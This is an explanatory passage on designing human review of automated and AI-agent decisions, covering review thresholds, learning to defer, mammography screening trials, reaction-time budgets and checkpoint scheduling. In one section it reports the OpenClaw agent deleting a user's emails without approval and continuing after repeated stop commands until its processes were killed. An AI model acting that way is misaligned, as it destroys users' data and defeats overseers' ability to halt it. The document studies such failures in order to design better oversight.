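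The invoice rule reduces to Chow's if the reviewer is perfect, so that *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. The agent should then ask when *p* > *c/L*, which is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. With an imperfect reviewer the threshold is

*p* > (*fB* + *c*) ÷ (*dL* + *fB*)

Review breaks even at an error chance of about 0.26 per cent for the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of wrong payments, and 1.5 per cent for the one who catches 15 per cent. If the company used Chow's threshold of 0.2 per cent with the weaker reviewer, reviewing invoices with an error chance between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent would cost more than it saved.

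Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman, who helped develop the levels of automation, dropped the assumption that people make no mistakes. Their *Human versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (2000) compares the expected value of giving a failure-detection task to a person or to a machine. The calculation needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

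Suppose the company could instead check its invoices with software that catches 75 per cent of wrong payments, blocks 3 per cent of good ones and costs almost nothing to run. The reviewer who catches 90 per cent prevents only £15 more loss per invoice than the software, but costs £20 more. The reviewer is therefore not worth paying for if the software is available, despite being well worth the money compared with no check at all.

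Researchers have since built systems that learn when to defer, or pass a case to a person. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel train a model to account for how the person who receives the case is likely to decide. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives a training method that is guaranteed to approach the best possible division of cases between model and person, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Its training data include the person's decisions alongside the correct answers.

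The system can therefore compare the model's accuracy with the clerk's on each kind of case. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time on handwritten invoices and the clerk 60 per cent, the model should handle them, despite its low confidence. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on foreign invoices and the clerk 97 per cent, those should go to the clerk unless asking costs too much. A rule that sent the clerk the cases with the lowest model confidence would wrongly send the handwritten invoices and leave the foreign ones with the model.

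The weak point of these methods is their data on human performance. Huang and colleagues note that such methods typically treat human accuracy as fixed and ignore how much effort people choose to make. A clerk who used to see every invoice and now sees only the unusual ones may not work the same way as when the training data was collected.

### When confidence scores mislead

Most organisations use a simpler method, a confidence threshold. The system handles a case alone if its score is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. This works if the scores are calibrated, so that about 1 per cent of payments given a 1 per cent chance of error are wrong. If a system gives a 0.1 per cent chance of error to payments that are wrong 2 per cent of the time, its estimate is well below the 0.26 per cent threshold and no one reviews them. The 90 per cent reviewer would have prevented £180 of expected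 loss on each of those payments for about £23.

A stricter threshold does not always reduce errors. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, examine systems in which one program proposes an answer, a second scores it, and the first revises it until the score is high enough or the attempts run out. They prove that raising the required score can't increase the share of answers released without review, but can increase the error rate among them. For example, a system might release a correct first answer at a cutoff of 0.8, but at 0.9 it would have to revise that answer and may release a wrong one that scores 0.92.

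One method has experts mark answers from a pilot run. It then tests each combination of cutoff and attempt limit, approves only those with strong statistical evidence of an error rate below the organisation's limit, and picks the approved combination that releases the most answers. On questions about financial reports, with a 5 per cent limit, the share released without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent as experts marked more answers, and about 1.2 per cent of released answers were wrong. Simple rules that trusted consistently high scores either broke the 5 per cent limit or released at most 1.3 per cent of answers. Even the better method left about three quarters of the questions to people.

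Calibration can also go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. If a clinic asked for a second radiologist only at score 10, installing the update would change which patients got one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, they had to reset the threshold because the data differed so much from the earlier data.

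### Is a person plus a machine better than either?

Designers often assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, in units of the spread of the results, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

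The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was in tasks where people chose among set options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

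The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

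In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to an approval step. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

Approval steps can still be useful where the AI is better than the person. Most of the experiments scored accuracy or something similar, but in many approvals one kind of error does far more harm than the other. The reviewer who catches 90 per cent of wrong invoices lowers accuracy from 99 per cent to about 97, because they block more good payments than frauds, but still saves the company £67 per invoice. The experiments do undermine the common assumption that a final human decision can only help. AI has also improved greatly since 2023,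 so adding a person probably now reduces accuracy on more tasks.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about people in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same 74 papers. They found that the typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The estimated effect of combining a person and an AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither differed clearly from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the estimates were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

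None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between them might explain the result, and the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons. Still, it seems plausible that people need to see outcomes to learn when a machine is unreliable. Many approvers never see them. For example, a clerk who blocks a payment may not hear whether it was fraudulent.

### Moving radiologists' decisions in breast screening

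Breast screening provides some of the best evidence from real work, because it involves many decisions and doctors eventually find out about many of the errors. Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so the radiologists spend nearly all their time on normal images.

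The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

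Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per thousand women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per thousand). The share of healthy women recalled was almost the same in both groups. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

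Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without in the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the new method passed as no worse, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Screening caught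 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

MASAI is strong evidence that a risk score can direct a second human decision to where it is useful. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test leaving the radiologist out. It also can't separate the effect of moving the second reading from the effect of marking suspicious areas. In late 2026 the British health service began recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial of AI-assisted screening that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

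PRAIM, a German study, kept both readings but changed what radiologists saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 12 sites and 119 radiologists. The radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. The software tagged 57 per cent of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it provided a "safety net": the radiologist first read the image without help, and an alert appeared only if they were about to pass it as clear. This order protects the radiologist's independent judgement while still allowing a second look.

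After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, 17.6 per cent more than the 5.7 found without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They saw 2,233 safety-net alerts, changed their minds on 1,077, and found 204 cancers as a result.

The size of the increase depends on the adjustment, because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to another program for the difficult ones, which left the AI group with easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group, and several checks gave similar results. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread, so the benefit to patients is less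 certain.

How much work AI saves also depends on where it is used in the process. Roy, Sossavi and Molière's review of such studies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, concludes that sorting mammograms with AI consistently halves radiologists' workload, while replacing the second radiologist may just move work to the meetings that settle disagreements. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an extra AI reader found more cancers but raised workload by 6 per cent and recalls by 11.3 per cent. Modelling of the same service suggested that using AI as the second reader for some mammograms would cut workload by 44 per cent and miss one cancer.

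### Mammograms that no person reads

The expected-loss rule can help evaluate the human readings of mammograms tagged "normal" in PRAIM. The AI group had 154,891 of these mammograms. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, one for every 7,745 mammograms. They also recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer they found. At the average of 39 seconds per mammogram, reading them all once takes about 84 hours per cancer found. Whether these readings are worthwhile depends on how a health service weighs an early diagnosis against frightening 94 healthy women and using two weeks of a radiologist's time.

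Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide the figures for a fuller calculation in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They applied an AI risk score to 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution and asked what would have happened if nobody had read those below a cutoff. Radiologists had read them all, so the records show which cancers a person would have caught. The first column below is included in the second.

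| | Scores up to 0.05 | Scores up to 0.20 | Scores above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 41,127 | 85,220 | 29,009 |
| Share with cancer (*p*) | 0.12% | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| Cancers the radiologist caught (*d*) | 30 of 49 (61%) | 141 of 223 (63%) | 575 of 641 (90%) |
| Healthy cases recalled (*f*) | 5.9% | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Unnecessary recalls per cancer caught | 81 | 41 | 6 |

Even if a radiologist's time were free, reading the mammograms with scores up to 0.20 would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 41 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would say that it is. The radiologists also caught a smaller share of the cancers in mammograms that the AI scored as low risk, probably because those cancers are hard for anyone to see. Applying a reviewer's overall detection rate to every case therefore overstates the value of checking the cases that a machine rates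 as safe.

The 0.20 cutoff gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This is a common way to choose a threshold, but it ignores how much harm each kind of error does. The cutoff would spare radiologists 75 per cent of their reading but miss 141 cancers that they had caught. Bernstein and colleagues consider whether radiologists with fewer images to read might find more cancers in the rest. If they caught 30 per cent of those they now miss, the net loss would be 121 cancers at the 0.20 cutoff and none at 0.05, which would still save 36 per cent of the reading. The 30 per cent is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure.

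*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women that tested letting AI decide which mammograms need a person to read them. Every mammogram went through standard double reading and, separately, through a process in which two radiologists, with AI support, read only those the AI had not rated as low risk. The second process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and found 7.3 cancers per thousand women instead of 6.3. However, it also raised recalls by 14.8 per cent, so it failed the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading on recalls.

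Eisemann and colleagues had instead predicted fewer recalls. When they modelled PRAIM with nobody reading the "normal" mammograms, recalls fell by 15 per cent. Their model removed those readings but kept every other decision the same. The Spanish radiologists, however, were reading a smaller, riskier set of images with AI support, and may have become more willing to recall patients.

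## Fitting the decision into the time available

A clerk who can spot 90 per cent of wrong payments can't help once the bank has sent the money. The detection rate *d* in the expected-loss rule must therefore be the chance that the reviewer catches an error in time to stop it. If the clerk reaches only half of the wrong payments before the bank sends them, *d* falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

### Adding up the stages

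A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The action then needs time to take effect. The reviewer can prevent the harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) ≤ *T*

where *T* is the time budget.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead and sounds an alarm. It will reach the obstruction in 6.7 seconds if it doesn't slow down. Hard braking stops the car in 75 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.5 seconds, so the driver must start braking within 4.2 seconds of the alarm. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to retake control, which covers the first four stages. The average driver therefore has 1.5 seconds to spare.

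Many drivers are slower than average. Average times for different groups and conditions ranged from under a second to nearly 20 seconds, and drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. A driver who needs 5 seconds starts braking 50 metres from the obstruction and hits it at about 62 km/h. A designer should therefore allow enough time for nearly every reviewer, because roughly half of them will be too late if the time allowed only just covers the average.

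A decision can come too late even when more time is available. Suppose an agent schedules a payment at four on Friday afternoon for a machine that arrived broken, and the bank will send the money at ten on Monday morning. The clerk has 66 hours to stop the payment but won't check the payment queue until Monday.

| Stage | Finished on Monday at |
|---|---|
| Notice: the clerk opens the queue and sees the payment | 9:30 |
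| Understand: the clerk phones the warehouse about the machine | 10:15 |
| Decide: the clerk chooses to cancel | 10:20 |
| Act: the clerk sends the cancellation | 10:25 |
| Take effect: the bank processes it | 10:55 |

The cancellation is 55 minutes late, even though the clerk worked on it for less than an hour, because almost all of the available time passed before anyone noticed the problem. If the agent scheduled payments for noon instead, the same clerk would finish with an hour to spare.

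Before nuclear regulators let a plant depend on its operators, they compare the time available with the time a crew needs to diagnose the problem and respond. German safety standards have long required automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance that applies this comparison to manual actions during fires. The commission expects plants to show that real crews can do the work, and to leave a margin for conditions that a drill can't reproduce.

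### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, and the crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the jet's identification equipment had a fault that its airmen didn't know about. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press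 Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In one minute, the crew had time to follow the procedure but not to discover that the computer was wrong. The computer's criteria for recognising a missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and a real missile could have killed them while they waited.

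A Patriot battery also shot down an American aircraft, killing its pilot, after the system classified the plane as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but most of the traffic in this war was friendly. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements.

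The board recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already had the final decision. They needed better information within the same minute, or a rule that kept returning aircraft out of danger. The board also called for safe return corridors, which would let planners make part of the decision before anyone took off.

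### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American brokerage Knight Capital had a much longer warning before its trading software failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a technician who installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server no longer checked whether it had already filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

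At 8:01, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the old code in an error message, which gave staff 89 minutes to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. They received 97 of these emails in that time. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so no one noticed the problem before the market opened.

After the market opened, senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't tell where it came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

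Nobody needed to understand the fault to stop the trading. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in under a second. An automatic stop at that point would have given the engineers the rest of the day to find the missed server.

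### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway.

Her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), include a timestamped screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. The IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she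 "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue noticed, understood and decided within about a minute, much faster than Knight's staff. The last stage failed because her message to the agent did not interrupt the commands. A stop control has to work outside the agent and be reachable from wherever the reviewer is likely to be.

She had asked the agent to get her consent, but only in the conversation. She said the large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to make room, and the agent lost her instruction. The same request had worked well on a test inbox too small to trigger compaction. A rule in the surrounding software that blocked deletions without approval would have survived compaction. The damage may have been easier to undo than she feared, because at least one command sent messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

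### When there is too little time

One remedy is to make the decision earlier, as a standing rule, when nobody is in a hurry, but this works only if the rule settles the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

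The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was waiting. They blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided every case. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules, users had approved 133 when asked. The rules didn't reliably save time either. The rule writers spent 129 seconds on average, including writing the rules, and the other group spent 142. Every request for private data in the test was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked no wanted requests, but 23 of the 35 rule writers still chose "ask". No real money or files were at stake, and the groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful. It does suggest that a company should check how many of its standing rules settle the decision in advance rather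 than put it off.

Slowing the process, the remedy Wiener overlooked, also limits the damage while a reviewer catches up. An agent that can delete only 20 messages a minute will delete at most 60 if it ignores commands for three minutes. The limit also slows good actions, which matters little when tidying an inbox but a great deal when freezing a stolen card.

Making an action reversible gives people more time to decide. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo afterwards. The time allowed for cancelling or undoing has to match the work. Ten seconds is enough to recall an email with a typo, but the clerk with the broken machine needed 85 minutes after opening the queue.

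Where even a brief delay is dangerous, the system can stop automatically and leave the restart to a person. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), trading halts for at least 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. After the shorter halts, each share reopens through an auction, which specialists at the exchange can run by hand if conditions require it, even if that takes longer than 15 minutes. This division makes sense because a simple rule can detect a large fall at once, but setting a fair price afterwards may take judgement.

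An automatic stop works only if its trigger detects the problem. Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since 1988 but did not halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators then lowered the thresholds to the present levels and added limits on price movements in individual shares, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. Knight needed a trigger that measured its own orders, because its error moved 37 shares by more than 10 per cent without dragging down the whole index, and so would not have tripped the market-wide breakers.

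Sometimes none of this leaves enough time, and the honest course is to leave the person out and say so, as German reactor designers do for the first half hour of an accident. Naming a clerk to approve payments that nobody could read in time is worse, because it falsely reassures managers. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer, including any queue, with the period in which people can undo the action. If the wait is longer, the designer has to add reviewers, ask earlier, block the action or admit that human oversight isn't effective. Using the average wait is too lenient, though, because some waits will be longer than average and may outlast that period.

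### Consent and veto under time pressure

A reviewer can consent too quickly when time is short, although requiring consent looks safer because a slow reviewer delays the action instead of missing it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

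The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't refuse or correct what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. An office manager could similarly approve the prompt "Delete duplicates in Contracts?" without realizing that the agent will also search the subfolders. A list of the files to be deleted would show the manager the extra ones.

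Under veto, the reviewer has to find a reason to interfere with something already going ahead. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a planned form of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers worked through simulated incidents, including communication failures and a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify it and added to their own workload, but waiting for more evidence meant taking over a situation already getting worse.

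Computer alerts didn't remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to set the threshold, and the alerts typically come too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems grow because they didn't know how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections.

Neither experiment compared consent with veto directly. Together they suggest that time pressure makes both less effective, and that consent keeps its advantage only if the reviewer can let the process wait. With an aircraft descending or a customer on the phone, a reviewer who is allowed to wait may be unable to in practice. Consent suits actions that are hard to undo but can be delayed with little harm, such as deleting a contract. Veto is reasonable when the action can be undone, or when delay does more harm than the occasional mistake, provided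 that nearly all reviewers could finish every stage before the deadline.

### When nobody answers

The default action matters most when the reviewer is asleep or busy with something else. Using the symbols of the expected-loss rule, going ahead without an answer has an expected loss of *pL*, and holding the action back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. The system should go ahead only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*

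With the same losses as before, £10,000 and £100, the best default depends on the kind of invoice.

| Payment | Chance it is wrong | Expected loss if paid | Expected loss if held | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount to a regular supplier | 0.1% | £10 | £100 | Pay |
| Average invoice | 1% | £100 | £99 | Little difference |
| First payment to a new supplier | 5% | £500 | £95 | Hold |

*p* should come from requests that nobody answered, because these may be riskier than the rest. For example, a fraudster who knows that payment requests go through when nobody answers might send an invoice just before a public holiday.

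Besanson recommends refusing whenever time runs out, as IMDA does when reviewers can't be reached. In his example, an agent's purchase order for €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager to approve, refuse or change it. A changed order goes through the checks again, and an unanswered one is refused. Besanson argues that letting unanswered orders through would remove the check just when reviewers are overloaded. His argument is convincing for purchases. However, the company chose the ten-minute limit, and no irreversible harm occurs when it expires, since the agent hasn't placed the order yet. A company whose managers are often in meetings could wait until the end of the day and lose only some time.

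When nobody answers in time, the system should default to whatever state people can most easily recover from, and refusing to act is not always the safe choice. If no analyst answers a request to freeze a card that may be stolen, the bank should freeze it, because one phone call can undo a mistaken freeze. If a driver doesn't respond to an alarm, the car should slow down and stop, because it can't safely carry on or switch itself off. An agent that is halfway through moving a contract should finish the copy and keep the original until somebody answers.

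## Placing decision points along a sequence of steps

Checking an agent's work less often saves time and attention but lets a single error spoil more of the work. Suppose an agent needs forty steps to tidy a shared drive. If it stops for the manager after every step, the manager might as well do the job by hand. If it asks only at the end, and it misread the dates in step 3, taking 4 March for 3 April, it may have put every later file in the wrong folder. The manager then has to search forty steps for the mistake and wait while the agent repeats most of the work.

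### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The agents ran to the end before asking for confirmation in most of the trials, and seven of the eight people disliked this. When something went wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

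1. They confirm, meaning that they look at the latest result and judge whether it is right.
2. If it is wrong, they diagnose the problem by going back to the last point they had confirmed and looking at each later step until they find the first bad one.
3. They correct the agent by telling it what went wrong.
4. They wait while the agent redoes that step and everything after it.

Suppose the reviewer has confirmed everything up to step *i*. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time they still need to reach a correct result if the remaining checks are in the best places. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

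*E*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosis covers steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers steps *m* to *j*. The last term is *V*(*m* − 1) because the reviewer now knows that everything before step *m* is right, but the repeated steps could go wrong again. *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *E*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt because it takes the same time under every schedule.

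Each value of *V* depends on later ones, so the program calculates them backwards from the end. *V* is zero after the final check because no work remains. The second-to-last step leaves only one place to check next. The step before that leaves two, and the program picks the quicker. Continuing to the start gives the best next check from every step. If a reviewer finds an error and the agent has to go back to step 6, the program has already calculated where to check next, and the result still applies unless the agent has changed its plan.

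### A task with two steps

Suppose an agent adds a date to each file's name and then sorts the files by name. Each step goes right 90 per cent of the time, and wrong dates make the sorting wrong too. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time can be left out, as Zhou and colleagues do, because it doesn't affect the best schedule. The reviewer has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

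Start with the time that remains once the reviewer has confirmed the dates, and call it *x*. The reviewer spends one unit confirming the sorting. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong, which adds one unit for diagnosis, one for redoing it, and *x* again for the next attempt:

*x* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33

If the reviewer checks after each step, the dates take another 1.33 units, for a total of 2.67.

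With one check at the end, call the total *y*. There is a 10 per cent chance that the dates are wrong, which means diagnosing one step, redoing two and starting again. There is a 9 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the dates are right and the sorting is wrong, which means diagnosing two steps, redoing one and then spending *x*:

*y* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *y* = 1.88

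The single check is quicker because the agent usually gets both steps right and has little to repeat when it doesn't. The advantage shrinks as the agent gets less reliable, and disappears when its reliability falls to about 62 per cent.

| Reliability of each step | Always one check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
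| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The benefit of a check partway through is easier to see in a task with more than two steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35 per cent of the time. With the same unit times, the recurrence gives 12.8 units for a ten-step task with one check at the end and 13.3 with a check after every step. Checking after steps 3, 6 and 10 takes 8.7 units, about a third less than either.

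Reliability also has a large effect on longer tasks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when reliability was 70 per cent or lower. The number of checks fell rapidly above 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the final check remained. When four of the steps were much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

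### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed per-step reliabilities of 87.5, 91 and 93 per cent. Each person did every task twice, once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end.

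The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81 per cent) preferred them. People spent more time confirming in total but less on each check, because they had fewer steps to think about. They also spent less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. The experiment probably overstates their benefit, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the assumed reliabilities, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and an extra check would only slow those runs down.

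Participants used only the model's schedule and a check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's schedule beats a sensible guess. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared it with checks placed at random. With the best average number of random checks, tasks took only slightly longer to complete than with the model's schedule. When a task's steps are much alike, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than their exact positions.

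### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that reviewers recognise a wrong result when they see it. In the small study that inspired the model, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had chosen badly. In the other three, people saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later, and they missed where it had started. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a programming agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident, and some participants misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them.

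In this model, a missed error does more harm than the time wasted on the check. Once a reviewer confirms step 3, they treat everything up to that point as right. If the dates were already wrong, the manager who finds misplaced files at the end will start looking at step 4, and may spend an hour correcting a sorting rule that was fine. A check that people often get wrong should therefore not count as a safe starting point for the next search.

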